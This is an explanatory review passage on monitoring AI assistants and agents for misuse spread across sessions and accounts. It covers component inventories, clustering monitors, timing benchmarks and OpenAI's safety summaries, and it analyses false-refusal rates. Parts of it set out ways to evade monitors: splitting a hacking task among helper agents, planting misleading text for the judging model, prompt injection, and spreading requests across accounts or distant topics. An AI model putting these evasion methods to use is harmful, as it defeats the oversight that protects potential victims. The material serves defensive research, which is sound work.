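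*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested a similar buffer against attacks on companies' AI agents, such as attempts to extract confidential data over several sessions. It compared a judge that read each session separately, one that read every message in order, and one that read a buffer of 50 selected fragments. The test used two sets of 54 scenarios. In the second set, a program had softened the wording so that some attacks were invisible in any single session.

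The judge that read everything and the judge that read one session at a time each lost about half their recall between the first set and the second. Only the buffer kept its recall. The full record fitted easily into the model's context window, so the loss didn't come from cutting off old messages. Giving a judge more history can evidently make it worse if most of that history is irrelevant. Azarafrooz cautions that the test used one family of models and untuned prompts, so it can show broad patterns but not rank particular systems.

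Brown and Bhargav's group later kept a buffer for each cluster of similar requests, which lets a monitor combine evidence from several accounts.

### Keeping a list of what the user has obtained

A suspicion score says little about which parts of a project a user already has. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, propose recording those parts directly. Experts first write a list of the components that each kind of attack requires. After each session, a language model reads the assistant's answers, but not the user's requests, and marks every listed component that the answers supplied. This gives a row of ones and zeros, vⱼ, for session j. The user's inventory after n sessions is

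V = v₁ ∨ v₂ ∨ … ∨ vₙ,

where ∨ means "or", so a component is in the inventory if any session supplied it. The monitor flags the user when the inventory contains a large enough share of the components for one attack.

This is close to the approach the National Research Council committee preferred, which was to search for specific patterns rather than anything unusual. Unlike the buffer, it also measures the combination of components a user has obtained. A user with five different components may have a complete set, which obtaining the same component ten times would not provide.

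Isak and Dressman compared three detectors on 336 scenarios involving phishing and an improvised incendiary weapon. All three used the same language model, so differences in their performance come mainly from what the model read and how each detector combined the results. The F1 score is high only when precision and recall are both high.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
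| The 20 most suspicious messages | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Inventory of components | about 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

Most of the improvement came simply from looking across sessions. The inventory raised recall by three percentage points more than a buffer did, or about five attacks if half the scenarios were attacks. That is too few to establish that the inventory is better.

Both methods held up fairly well when the researchers added harmless sessions. But when copies of one session filled much of the history, the buffer's recall fell from 59% to 43% and the inventory's fell from 73% to 66%. These results are noisy, since the buffer's recall had risen to 71% at intermediate levels of repetition. Removing duplicates, as Brown and Bhargav's group does in its own buffer, might solve much of the problem.

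The high precision in the table depends on attacks being common in the test. If half the scenarios were attacks, the inventory would have wrongly flagged 3% to 4% of the rest. On the same million accounts as before, it would flag 375 harmful users and roughly 36,000 harmless ones, so its precision would again be about 1%.

Some of the cases counted as harmless were failed attacks. This makes sense for a detector meant to recognise what a user has obtained, but a provider would also want to know about the attempts, for the same reason it should keep refused requests. Isak and Dressman recommend tracking intent separately, so a provider could use both kinds of evidence.

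Ignoring the user's stated purpose makes the inventory harder to deceive, but it also removes evidence that could clear an honest user. A web developer may build login pages and programs that send email, both of which are on the list for phishing. A toxicologist could likewise accumulate items on the list for a chemical attack. The harmless conversations in the test came largely from WildChat's general users, so the test provides little evidence of how often the inventory would flag people in such professions.

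The problem gets worse with time because nothing leaves the inventory. Suppose that an attack has five components and that a harmless professional has an independent one in 1,000 chance of obtaining each of them in any session. The chance of having at least three of the five is about 0.1% after 50 sessions and 74% after 1,000. A provider could delete old entries after some months, but it would then miss projects that take longer.

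The experts also have to foresee each attack before the monitor can detect it. Isak and Dressman suggest extending the method to chemical and biological weapons, where the lists would be sensitive documents. They assume an attacker uses only one account.

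## Linking requests across accounts

The user-level buffer and the inventory of components each track a single account, so neither can link requests that one person makes from two accounts. The stateful monitor that Brown and Bhargav's group proposed in May 2026 can sometimes link them by finding similar requests from different accounts. The group built it to catch hacking, where the parts of an attack often resemble one another, but the parts of a project that mixes chemistry and biology may not be similar enough for the monitor to link.

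### One user with many accounts

A model has no record of earlier requests when a user starts a new conversation, whether or not the user also changes accounts. To measure how much this helps an attacker, Isak and Dressman divided two harmful tasks into steps and gave them to nine models. When all the steps came in one message, the attack succeeded 18.7% of the time on average. The rate rose to 26% when the steps came one by one in the same conversation, and to 37.4% when each step had a new conversation, though at least two of the models showed no real increase. An attacker who also changes accounts gets nothing more from the model, but the provider loses the identifier that would connect the conversations.

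Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which would be unremarkable for a busy programmer. Anthropic connected the accounts through IP addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and in some cases other companies had seen the same people on their own platforms. These are a company's claims about its competitors, but they show how much evidence a provider has besides the text of the requests.

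The copying was also easier to notice than a weapons project probably would be. Hundreds of accounts sent variations of one prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability. But one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with its other customers' requests. A provider that correctly linked all those accounts would have grouped unrelated people with the copiers.

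Social networks have worked on this problem for longer. *TeleTwin* (2026), a study of information campaigns on Telegram, describes how researchers moved from looking for individual fake accounts to looking for coordination, such as many accounts promoting the same topic at the same time. It adds that language models have made these surface signals easy to avoid. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) lists other evidence that platforms use, including networks of contacts and patterns of activity over time, but warns that the same accounts reappearing in several places is not suspicious in itself, since colleagues and classmates often do this too.

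Isak and Dressman suggest that future work connect accounts through payment methods, devices, authentication tokens or IP addresses, which are harder to acquire in large numbers than user names. Brown and Bhargav's group instead connects requests by their content.

### A hacking attack divided among agents

To test their monitor, Brown and Bhargav's group built an attack meant to evade ordinary monitors. They adapted ARTEMIS, an existing system in which one AI agent supervises several others. The supervisor runs on gpt-oss-120b, a freely available OpenAI model, and receives the whole hacking task. It gives narrow pieces of the task to helpers that run on GPT-5.2, a stronger model, describing each as ordinary engineering work, and then combines their results. The monitor has access only to the information the helpers receive.

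On ten difficult hacking exercises, gpt-oss-120b solved none alone and 37% to 40% with ten helpers, so the strong model gave it considerable uplift. With twenty helpers it solved only 20%, perhaps because the work became harder to coordinate, though ten exercises are too few to be sure. GLM-5 solved 90% alone and 90% to 100% when it supervised helpers, so the helpers added little. The attack is therefore most useful to someone whose own model can plan a task but can't carry it out.

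### Scoring, clustering and reading together

The stateful monitor handles each new request in five steps:

1. A standard monitor reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives them a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. A separate model turns the same text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings usually have similar embeddings.
3. The monitor compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster. If the nearest one is similar enough, the request joins that cluster and the centre shifts slightly. If not, the request starts a new cluster.
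4. The cluster keeps its most suspicious requests in a buffer, whichever accounts they came from, and discards duplicates.
5. If the request is suspicious, or the cluster has collected enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the new request alongside the most suspicious ones in the buffer. It then decides whether to allow the new request or refuse it.

To compare an embedding e with a cluster's centre c, the monitor multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results:

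similarity = e₁c₁ + e₂c₂ + … + eₙcₙ.

The monitor also uses a sum to decide whether a cluster has collected enough evidence. It adds the k highest scores in the buffer. The total must exceed a threshold, and at least k earlier requests must score above a minimum. Suppose k is 5, the threshold is 2.5 and the minimum is 0.4. Five requests that each score 0.55 total 2.75, so they would trigger a review even if they came from five accounts and none of them stood out. One request with a score of 0.95 in a cluster of innocuous ones would not meet this test, though its score alone would probably prompt a review.

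Under its instructions, the language model in the last step should treat similar offensive steps in several sessions as much stronger evidence than repetition in one session, and it should regard the suspicion scores as hints. It should not refuse a request merely because someone mentions security flaws or the rewards companies pay for finding them. The instructions also include a warning that the policy is deliberately conservative and that its false alarms may cause harm.

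Clustering makes this affordable. With one million stored transcripts, comparing every pair would take about 500 billion comparisons, and a provider would have to repeat much of that work as new requests arrived. Comparing only the new request with every stored transcript would take a million. If the transcripts fall into 10,000 clusters, comparing the request with the centres takes just 10,000. The cost of one request is roughly

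n·M + M·log M + q·C,

plus a fixed amount for the standard monitor. M is the number of clusters, n is the length of the embedding, and C is the cost of having the language model read several transcripts. The middle term is the work of sorting the clusters by similarity. The value of q is 1 if the request goes to the language model and 0 if it doesn't. Because q is nearly always 0, about 99% of the simulated traffic had almost no extra delay.

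The saving depends on having far fewer clusters than transcripts. More varied traffic would need more clusters, and the data the monitor stored grew in proportion to the number of clusters.

### Results on simulated traffic

Brown and Bhargav's group hid the attacks among public records of agents and chatbots doing harmless work, such as fixing software or navigating websites. They used either 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. The standard and stateful monitors both used GPT-4.1 mini to make judgements, so the comparison mainly tests the effect of what each monitor gave the model to read.

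The table shows recall per campaign, where a campaign is all the conversations that belong to one attack. A campaign counts as caught if the monitor refuses any of its harmful requests. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refuses something.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
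|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The stateful monitor does better in every comparison. At 85% recall, it raises less than half as many false alarms, which is probably the most useful result for a provider. The size of its advantage is less certain because the test used only 50 attack tasks. At a false-positive rate of 1.47%, the difference between the monitors is about five tasks. The researchers repeated the test with five samples of harmless traffic but added no new attacks.

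They also say that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. The false-positive rates show this more clearly than the recall figures, where the gap is 6 to 12 percentage points when harmless traffic outnumbers harmful traffic 10 to one and about 11 points at 100 to one. At 10 to one, the stateful monitor caught up to 87.2% of campaigns with a false-positive rate no higher than 3.09%. At 100 to one, it caught slightly fewer with a false-positive rate of 4.30%. The standard monitor judges each session separately, so the volume of other people's traffic shouldn't affect its tradeoff between recall and false positives.

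The limited space in each buffer probably explains part of the decline. Suppose the language model sees the ten most suspicious earlier requests in a cluster, and the cluster contains ten requests from an attack, each scoring two standard deviations above the harmless average. If the cluster also contains 100 harmless requests whose scores follow a bell curve, about two of them will score higher, so attack requests will still fill eight of the ten places. If it contains 1,000 harmless requests, about 23 will score higher, so the language model will read the newest request beside ten harmless ones.

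A larger number of harmless requests also raises the total of the highest scores, so more clusters get unnecessary reviews. A provider could raise the threshold, but it would then miss small campaigns. It could delete old requests sooner, but that would help anyone who spreads their requests over a long time.

### What a rate of 1.47% means

Among 10 million harmless conversations, a false-positive rate of 1.47% would mean 147,000 with at least one wrongful refusal. Both monitors would interrupt that many at this setting, but the stateful monitor would catch about 66 of every 100 campaigns, compared with 55 for the standard monitor. At 85% recall, the stateful monitor would interrupt 430,000 harmless conversations and the standard monitor would interrupt 901,000.

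These rates are high for a system that refuses requests. A programmer who had 200 conversations with an agent in a year would have a 95% chance of at least one wrongful refusal if the errors were independent. If the monitor were used to choose accounts for review, its flags would also need a further check. In the test with 27,200 harmless conversations, a rate of 1.47% means about 400 false alarms. Even if the monitor had flagged all 272 harmful conversations, they would have made up only about 40% of the flags. If a real service had 1,000 harmful conversations for every 10 million harmless ones, they would make up at most 0.7% of the flags at the same false-alarm rate.

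Some of the false alarms may result from the policy Brown and Bhargav's group chose. They treated hacking exercises from public competitions as forbidden so that they would have realistic attacks to detect. They don't claim that a real provider should refuse requests for help with these exercises. A provider with a narrower policy might have fewer false alarms.

But real traffic could also be harder to judge than the harmless traffic in this test. If 200 students on a security course start an assignment on the same day, their provider will see similar and rather suspicious requests from 200 accounts. The students share a goal, and the language model is instructed to treat this pattern as strong evidence of misuse. A toxicology class could cause the same problem for a monitor of chemistry questions.

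Azarafrooz tested this kind of false alarm on a small scale, using 14 harmless scenarios designed to resemble attacks across sessions. In some, a long series of routine approvals ended with one more request for approval. In others, agents working side by side each received half of an instruction. A judge that read each session separately wrongly flagged nine of the 14, one that read the full record flagged seven, and one that read only a buffer of selected fragments flagged three. On 14 ordinary harmless scenarios, the judge that read sessions separately flagged three and the other two flagged none, so a test on ordinary scenarios alone would have missed the full-record judge's false alarms.

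A false alarm from a shared cluster is also harder to explain to the user. The monitor might block an ordinary request mainly because it resembles a stranger's attack, and the provider could not show the user this evidence without revealing the stranger's conversation.

### How much earlier the monitor catches an attack

Brown and Bhargav's group reports about 30% earlier detection, measured by the number of harmful steps an attacker takes before the monitor flags one. If the monitor never flags a campaign, the group counts all of its steps. With 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, the number of steps fell from 37.2 to 25.4, a reduction of 32%.

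The paper calls this measure TTD₉₉ in the text but TTD₉₀ in a figure caption, where TTD stands for time to detect. The subscript is probably a percentile, meaning that 99% or 90% of campaigns were detected within the time given. With 50 attack tasks, the 99th percentile would depend almost entirely on the one or two that took longest to detect, while the 90th would be somewhat more stable.

On either reading, the figure may reflect missed attacks more than speed. At these settings, the standard monitor missed 31.7% of campaigns and the stateful monitor missed 15%. Missed campaigns count at their full length, so they probably make up most of the slowest tenth. The figure could therefore be lower for the stateful monitor because it missed fewer long campaigns, even if it caught the others no sooner.

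The two monitors probably also had different false-positive rates in this comparison. The stateful monitor's rate was 4.30%. The standard monitor's was probably below the 2.72% it had in the other test, because it caught fewer campaigns here (68.3%, compared with 75%). A fairer comparison would set both monitors to the same false-positive rate and look at the campaigns that both caught.

### Two months of attempts to defeat the monitor

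Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the stateful monitor. They made more than 100,000 attempts across 2,985 sessions and 1,159 user IDs. They knew how the monitor worked, could see its suspicion scores and cluster assignments, and could reset its memory. Few real attackers would have these advantages.

The exercise showed that parts of one attack could land in neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review, and that ambiguous requests could stay in a cluster's memory too long and cause false alarms. In response, Brown and Bhargav's group let the monitor consider several related clusters for each request, removed duplicates and ranked the rest by suspicion.

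Some attackers planted false information in their conversations to mislead the language model that reads the evidence. The monitor caught 528 of 644 such sessions, or 82%. Any monitor that pools users' text has this weakness to some degree, because what a person writes in one account can influence how the monitor judges another. The monitor also caught all 29 sessions in which attackers divided a task within a single conversation.

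The researchers were surprised that the monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, which don't depend on splitting up a task. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Longer conversations helped much less. The share of requests flagged rose as the conversation grew from under 2,000 tokens to between 2,000 and 8,000, and then stopped rising.

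They think this is because people trying to get past a safeguard reuse variations of the same attempt, even when they switch accounts. Comparing requests for similarity is a good way to find such repetition. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) likewise recommends looking for near-duplicates of requests the system has already refused. A refusal in one account could then count as evidence when a similar request appears in another. A monitor that follows only one account would miss this link.

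The finding may not apply as well to a careful person who makes few attempts. The six attackers used almost 200 user IDs each on average and kept returning to a limited set of tasks, so they left many related traces. The reported increase also covers only attacks. The monitor is designed to treat requests as more suspicious as evidence accumulates in a cluster, so harmless users in busy clusters may also have faced more refusals.

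### Similar requests and complementary ones

Requests from the same project don't have to be similar. Someone may need both chemistry and biology because each provides something the other doesn't. The stateful monitor groups requests into clusters by similarity, and it can assess how requests combine only if they are in the same cluster or closely related ones. It may therefore miss the connection between a chemistry request and a biology request.

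This works for hacking because, as Brown and Bhargav's group argue, the parts of an attack share subtle features that come from their common goal. Agents working on one computer system are likely to meet the same files and names, even if their jobs differ. The embedding also covers everything in an agent's current context, so the monitor has plenty of material to match. A chemistry question to a chatbot, however, may be only a sentence or two long. It could contain a trace of the wider project, such as an unusual substance that also appears in a biology question, but it may just as easily look like part of a chemistry course.

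Azarafrooz distinguishes attacks that accumulate, where each stage builds on the last, from attacks that compose, where the fragments look unrelated and form an attack only when combined. Clustering should work best when an attacker repeats or extends earlier work, but a project that combines distant subjects is closer to the second kind.

Research on memory for AI agents gives another reason for doubt, because it shows that two passages can be close in an embedding without being useful for the same purpose. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) tested whether the similarity of the text associated with two questions about long dialogues predicted that both needed the same evidence. Across 1,000 pairs of questions, the AUC was 0.548, barely better than chance. The study did not involve misuse, and different text might give a better result.

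Requiring several suspicious requests in one cluster makes the problem worse. Suppose a project consists of seven questions and the monitor needs five suspicious requests to review a cluster. If three of the questions fall in a chemistry cluster, two in a biology cluster and two in an equipment cluster, no cluster will contain enough of the project's questions to trigger a review. The monitor could still review a question that was suspicious by itself, but it would probably show the language model other people's questions on the same subject instead of the rest of the project.

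A provider could broaden the clusters by accepting less similar requests. Sufficiently broad clusters would group chemistry with biology, but they would also include questions from students, doctors, farmers and everyone else who asks about living things or substances. The harmful requests would then compete with far more harmless ones for places in the buffer. Assigning each request to several clusters, as the final version does, may reduce this problem for neighbouring topics, but it was meant for attacks split between nearby clusters, not for those spread over distant subjects.

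Brown and Bhargav's group did not test chemistry, biology or any mixture of the two, so this remains a prediction. Researchers could check the most important part of it without building a full monitor. They could take existing sets of decomposed questions, embed them along with a large sample of ordinary traffic, and count how often two questions from one project fall in the same cluster, comparing projects in one science with projects that mix two. If questions from the mixed projects were split across clusters much more often, a better language model in the last step would not help, because it would never receive the questions together.

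The inventory that Isak and Dressman propose is better suited to combinations, because its components can come from unrelated subjects. In their test, the inventory did only slightly better than the buffer, which selected messages by their similarity to descriptions of attacks. But all the messages in that buffer already belonged to one user, so the buffer didn't have to link accounts, which the stateful monitor's clusters have to do.

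A provider might therefore link accounts by payment method, device or timing, and keep one inventory for each linked group. It could then combine a chemistry question from one account with a biology question from another, even if the text of the two isn't similar. Nobody appears to have tested this for chemical or biological misuse, and sharing an inventory would make mistakes in linking accounts more serious.

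In the earlier example, an honest professional was very unlikely to collect three of an attack's five components by accident in 50 sessions, but had a 74% chance of doing so in 1,000. If a provider treated 20 such people at one university as a single user because they shared a network, their joint inventory would cover 1,000 sessions after 50 each. Linking accounts only if they also shared a payment method would separate many of these people, but not those whose laboratory pays for their accounts.

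## Whether the alarm comes in time

A monitor can flag an attack too early as well as too late. If an agent has already emailed stolen passwords to a stranger, the provider can close the account but can't get the passwords back. If the user has asked only for a company's address, the provider has no good reason to stop them, even if they later turn out to be a thief. Brown and Bhargav's group measured speed by counting the harmful steps an attacker took before the monitor flagged one. By that measure, an earlier flag is always better, even if the monitor has almost no evidence yet.

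Most tests count early and late flags alike as successes, because they check only whether the monitor flagged a harmful conversation at some point. Pramod and colleagues at the University of Oxford designed their October 2026 benchmark to test timing separately from detection.

### The harm window

The benchmark marks the part of each harmful transcript in which a flag would be both justified and useful. This harm window opens at E, the first message in which the agent commits to anything harmful. It closes at X, the agent's first tool call once it has committed to the user's overall goal. (A tool call is an instruction to a program, such as an email client.) If t is the position of the monitor's first flag, the interval metric is

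credit = 1 if E ≤ t ≤ X, and 0 otherwise.

Later flags don't count, since a real monitor would have ended the conversation at the first one.

In the invented transcript below, a user wants to trick a landlord's tenants into paying their rent into the wrong account.

| Message | What happens | A first flag here is |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | The user asks for the tenants' names, and the agent finds them in a public directory | Early |
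| 3–4 | The user asks for a letter about the landlord's new bank details, and the agent drafts it | Early |
| 5 | The user asks the agent to log in to the landlord's email with a stolen password | Early |
| 6 | The agent says it will log in (E) | Timely |
| 7–9 | The agent logs in, the user asks it to send the letter, and it agrees | Timely |
| 10 | The agent sends the letter (X) | Timely |
| 11–12 | The user asks for a spreadsheet to track the payments, and the agent makes one | Late |

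A flag at message 4 scores zero because the benchmark's rules don't count an unsent draft as harmful. That rule is defensible, since an honest landlord who changed banks could ask for the same letter. A flag at message 12 is correct about the user, but it also scores zero because the tenants already have the letter. It might still give the landlord time to warn them, so a late flag isn't always useless.

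Raising the threshold can never increase recall, but it can improve timing. Suppose the monitor gives message 4 a suspicion score of 6 out of 10 and message 6 a score of 9. With a threshold of 5, the monitor first flags message 4, which is too early. Raising the threshold to 8 moves the first flag to message 6, which earns full credit. The best threshold for recall may therefore not be the best for timing.

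### Where the transcripts came from

Pramod and colleagues started with 582 harmful and 583 harmless tasks from DecomposedHarm, an earlier dataset that splits agent tasks into innocuous requests. The dataset contained only the users' messages. Gemma 4, a freely available Google model, wrote the agent's replies and tool calls and made up the tools' results.

The full benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts. These include the 1,165 basic ones, 582 that interleave harmless requests with the harmful ones, and the 1,644 refusal twins described earlier. The other 2,828 involve prompt injection, in which the harmful instruction comes from something the agent reads, such as an email, rather than from the user.

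For the decomposition transcripts, another model, Claude Opus 5, chose the start of each harm window without seeing the user's stated goal. It found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 harmful transcripts, so the timing results cover the other 1,059, whose windows have a median length of ten messages. When GPT-5.6 Sol relabelled 40 of the transcripts, it chose the same starting message in 27. Most of the disagreements were about whether an action was harmful at all, so the start of the window is partly a matter of judgement.

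### Good detection with poor timing

The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations. Fourteen gave a general language model different sets of instructions, and three used ready-made safety classifiers. The table gives results for four of the fourteen, with Gemma 4 as the monitor and a false-positive rate of at most 10%. Recall counts a flag anywhere in a harmful transcript, while the next two columns count only first flags inside the harm window.

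| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC | Recall | Timely, best threshold | Timely, threshold set beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 33% |
| The whole conversation, for the user's overall intent | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 4% |
| The whole conversation, for the agent's current action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 26% |
| Quotations from the conversation that another prompt selected | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 36% |

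The monitor with the highest recall has the worst timing in the table. Even the monitor with the best timing places its first flag inside the window only half the time, and that figure is inflated because the researchers chose the threshold after seeing the results. The last column gives more realistic figures, for which they set each threshold on a tenth of the harmless transcripts and tested it on the rest, averaging over 500 random divisions. With thresholds set this way, the monitor that reads only one message has better timing than either monitor that reads the full conversation.

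Switching to Qwen3.6, a newer freely available model, didn't solve the problem. It reached 54% with its best instructions and threshold, but only 32% with the same instructions and a threshold set beforehand.

An AUC can't reveal this weakness, because it is normally calculated from the highest score in each transcript, wherever that score occurs. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Detection Is Not Early Warning* with a failure unrelated to misuse, in which a language model repeats itself until it reaches its length limit. A rule that flags a response only when it hits the limit has an AUC of 0.999, though by then the model has wasted all of its available length. About two-thirds of the time, a probe with nearly the same AUC on those responses raised its first alarm before the repetition began.

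### Why most of the mistimed flags are early

In the Oxford benchmark, with thresholds set beforehand, none of the main monitors flagged more than 3% of the harmful transcripts too late. But the monitor that judged overall intent flagged 89% of them too early.

Some of this comes from the scoring rule. That monitor also reads the user's messages, and it often flagged the request just before the agent agreed to it, like message 5 in the invented example. Such a flag gets no credit because the window always starts at one of the agent's messages. When Pramod and colleagues counted only scores on the agent's messages, the monitor's best result rose from 17% to 41%. I would rather have the flag on the request, since that stops the agent before it acts.

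The researchers examined 21 flags that came even earlier, more than one message before the window opened. Eighteen were on preparation, such as drafting a phishing email or searching for someone's login details. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the label was probably late, and only one was a false alarm.

Whether a flag on preparation is a mistake depends on what the provider does with it. Blocking an account over an unsent draft seems excessive, but a reviewer might well want to see the draft. Pramod and colleagues acknowledge that the interval metric overstates how badly the monitors are calibrated. The best monitor's score rose from 50% to 63% when the window opened four messages sooner, and to 86% when it opened 16 messages sooner.

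The benchmark doesn't measure how often honest people would set off these early flags. Its harmless transcripts are ordinary tasks with a similar structure, and they aren't designed to include the same alarming preparation for a legitimate purpose, such as drafting fake phishing emails to test a company's staff.

The refusal twins have a similar weakness because their users still made harmful requests, but they show how much the monitors rely on earlier messages. Each twin is identical to a harmful transcript until the agent refuses, so a monitor that flags the original before that point must also flag the twin. The monitor that scored overall intent also rated the refusal itself as suspicious. With most models, it gave that message an average score between 8.0 and 9.3 out of 10, apparently because the agent's explanation confirmed that the user wanted something harmful.

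### Early flags and false alarms in another test

Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) use a different window in *StepSafe*. It opens when the risk first becomes visible and closes at the last step where stopping the agent would still prevent the harm. They tested monitors on 4,033 recorded agent runs. The table includes the larger version of their own monitor, also called StepSafe.

| Monitor | Harmful runs not stopped in time | Safe runs wrongly flagged |
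|---|---|---|
| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 65.3% |
| AgentDoG | 8.2% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 17.5% |
| StepSafe | 21.7% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 11.5% |

The first column counts any flag before the deadline as a success, however early. ShieldAgent does very well in that column but poorly in the second, because it flags most runs, including safe ones.

The same researchers also came closer to testing the case of honest people who do alarming things. They assembled 327 pairs of runs in which both runs had the same task but only one was harmful. The smaller version of StepSafe judged both runs correctly in 75.5% of the pairs and flagged both in 16.5%. A similar set of pairs would make the Oxford benchmark's early flags much easier to interpret.

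### Showing a monitor more history

Pramod and colleagues ran nine models with the current message alone and with the whole conversation. Including the whole conversation raised every model's AUC by 0.03 to 0.09. But when the monitor judged overall intent, its timing got worse for every model, probably because the suspicion score rose during the preparation and crossed the threshold before the agent had done anything harmful.

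For all nine models, the monitor timed its alarms better when it judged only the agent's current action, using the conversation as background, than when it saw only one message. However, these comparisons used the best threshold for each monitor, and the advantage disappeared for Gemma 4 when the researchers set the threshold beforehand. More history clearly helps a monitor decide whether a conversation is harmful, but the evidence that it improves timing is weaker.

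What the monitor is asked to judge matters even more for prompt injection. On prompt-injection transcripts, a monitor that judged overall intent did barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.52, while one that judged the agent's action reached 0.985. Every transcript contained a malicious instruction, even when the agent ignored it, so the text looked suspicious either way.

*SafetyDrift* (2026) reports less benefit from showing a monitor earlier steps, in a small test with 38 harmful runs and 34 safe ones. Giving a language model three steps of context raised its detection rate only slightly, to 58%, and increased its false-positive rate to 47%. A monitor that estimated how likely each run was to end in a violation detected 95% of the harmful runs, with about 3.7 steps of warning, and wrongly flagged four of the 34 safe runs (12%).

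The researchers used the interleaved transcripts to test whether harmless requests can hide a harmful project within one conversation. Each gap between two harmful requests had a 50% chance of receiving a harmless one, so a project with seven harmful requests would gain about three harmless ones. Recall fell by only one to five percentage points with Gemma 4, and timing hardly changed.

This dilution is much milder than in the user histories that Brown and Sabbaghi's group tested, where harmless requests could outnumber harmful ones by hundreds to one. Length may also have helped the monitors. The interleaved harmful transcripts averaged 42 messages, while the harmless ones used for comparison averaged fewer than 28. A monitor flags a transcript if any message scores above the threshold, so a longer transcript has more chances to be flagged.

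### From the benchmark to a large service

Gemma 4 was given the harmful goal when it wrote the transcripts, so they could contain clues that real conversations wouldn't. To check this, Pramod and colleagues rewrote 50 harmful transcripts without giving the model the goal. The AUC after eight messages fell only from 0.885 to 0.881, which suggests that such clues had little effect. The test doesn't show how the monitors would perform with real tools, which fail and return irrelevant material.

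The false-positive limit is a bigger obstacle, because it lets the monitor wrongly flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts. In the trial by Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's production system refused 0.05% of queries. The 10% limit is 200 times that figure, although one counts transcripts and the other counts queries. With a 10% false-positive rate, a provider could use the monitor only to select conversations for a second check.

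Raising the threshold might not be enough, because many of the monitors give their maximum score to some harmless transcripts. If 3% of harmless transcripts score 10 out of 10, any threshold that flags the harmful transcripts scoring 10 will also flag at least 3% of the harmless ones. When the researchers tried a 2% limit on false positives with Gemma 4, five of the six combinations of main monitor and type of attack had no usable threshold. The decomposition test also had only 525 harmless transcripts, so even a monitor that flagged none of them could have an actual false-positive rate of about 0.6%.

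Pramod and colleagues don't compare projects in one field with projects that combine two, so their results can't show whether mixing chemistry and biology would help a monitor flag a project sooner.

The harm window would also be hard to apply to such a project, because it depends on an agent doing something harmful within the transcript. A person who asks a chatbot about chemistry and biology for such a project would do the harm somewhere else, so the transcript may contain neither E nor X.

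Researchers could instead base a window on an inventory like Isak and Dressman's. The window might open when the user obtains the first component that few harmless people need, and close when they obtain the last one the project requires. Nobody appears to have tried this, and it would be hard to choose when the window opens, because the early questions in such a project may include nothing as suspicious as a phishing email.

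## Safety notes carried between conversations at OpenAI

A provider that sees an early warning sign can have the model answer the user's next questions more carefully instead of blocking the user. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a system of this kind for ChatGPT, which OpenAI announced on 14 May 2026. The system gives the model short notes about earlier conversations, called safety summaries. These notes deal with suicide, self-harm and violence against other people, but the company said it might explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

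### From an angry message to a cautious answer

Suppose a man tells ChatGPT on Monday that his former girlfriend humiliated him and that he wants her to be afraid of him. On Thursday he starts a new conversation and asks how to find where an old friend lives. People ask this for many good reasons, and a model given only that conversation would probably help.

With safety summaries, a separate model trained for safety reasoning could write a note about Monday's conversation, perhaps "The user said he wanted to frighten a former partner." ChatGPT could then read Thursday's question alongside the note. It might decline to help find the address, ask the man how he is doing and encourage him to talk to someone he trusts. The note should not affect how it answers an unrelated request, such as one for a soup recipe.

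The stateful monitors described earlier also keep evidence from past requests, but they use it to decide whether to flag or refuse a request. With safety notes, the answering model uses the evidence itself and can respond with anything from a normal answer to a refusal. A mistaken note may therefore do less harm than a mistaken flag.

OpenAI reserves safety notes for rare, high-risk situations but has not published the exact rule that triggers one. Psychiatrists and psychologists helped it decide when to write a note, how much of the earlier conversation matters and how long the model should take it into account. A note is supposed to contain only facts relevant to safety, unlike ChatGPT's ordinary memory, which personalises answers. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time but doesn't say how long, or whether users can read and correct them.

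OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* makes clear that users can't avoid the system by turning off memory. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, even a temporary chat, which stays out of the user's history, may draw on earlier conversations for limited safety purposes. This is reasonable, since the man in the example could otherwise avoid the system by changing a setting, but it also means that someone with a mistaken note can't opt out.

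Mint's *Think twice before typing!* describes OpenAI's harsher measures for serious threats, including human review, bans and, in extreme cases, reports to the police. OpenAI also lets adult users nominate a friend or relative for it to alert if the user seems at risk of suicide. Business Standard's *OpenAI to alert 'Trusted Contact' if it detects potential self-harm risk* reports that trained staff review each case before an alert goes out. OpenAI mentions no such review for safety summaries, presumably because giving a more cautious answer is much less intrusive than alerting a friend or relative.

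### What improved by 50%

OpenAI reports that safe responses improved by 50% in one test and by 16% to 52% in three others. It doesn't say whether these are relative gains or percentage points, and it gives no baselines.

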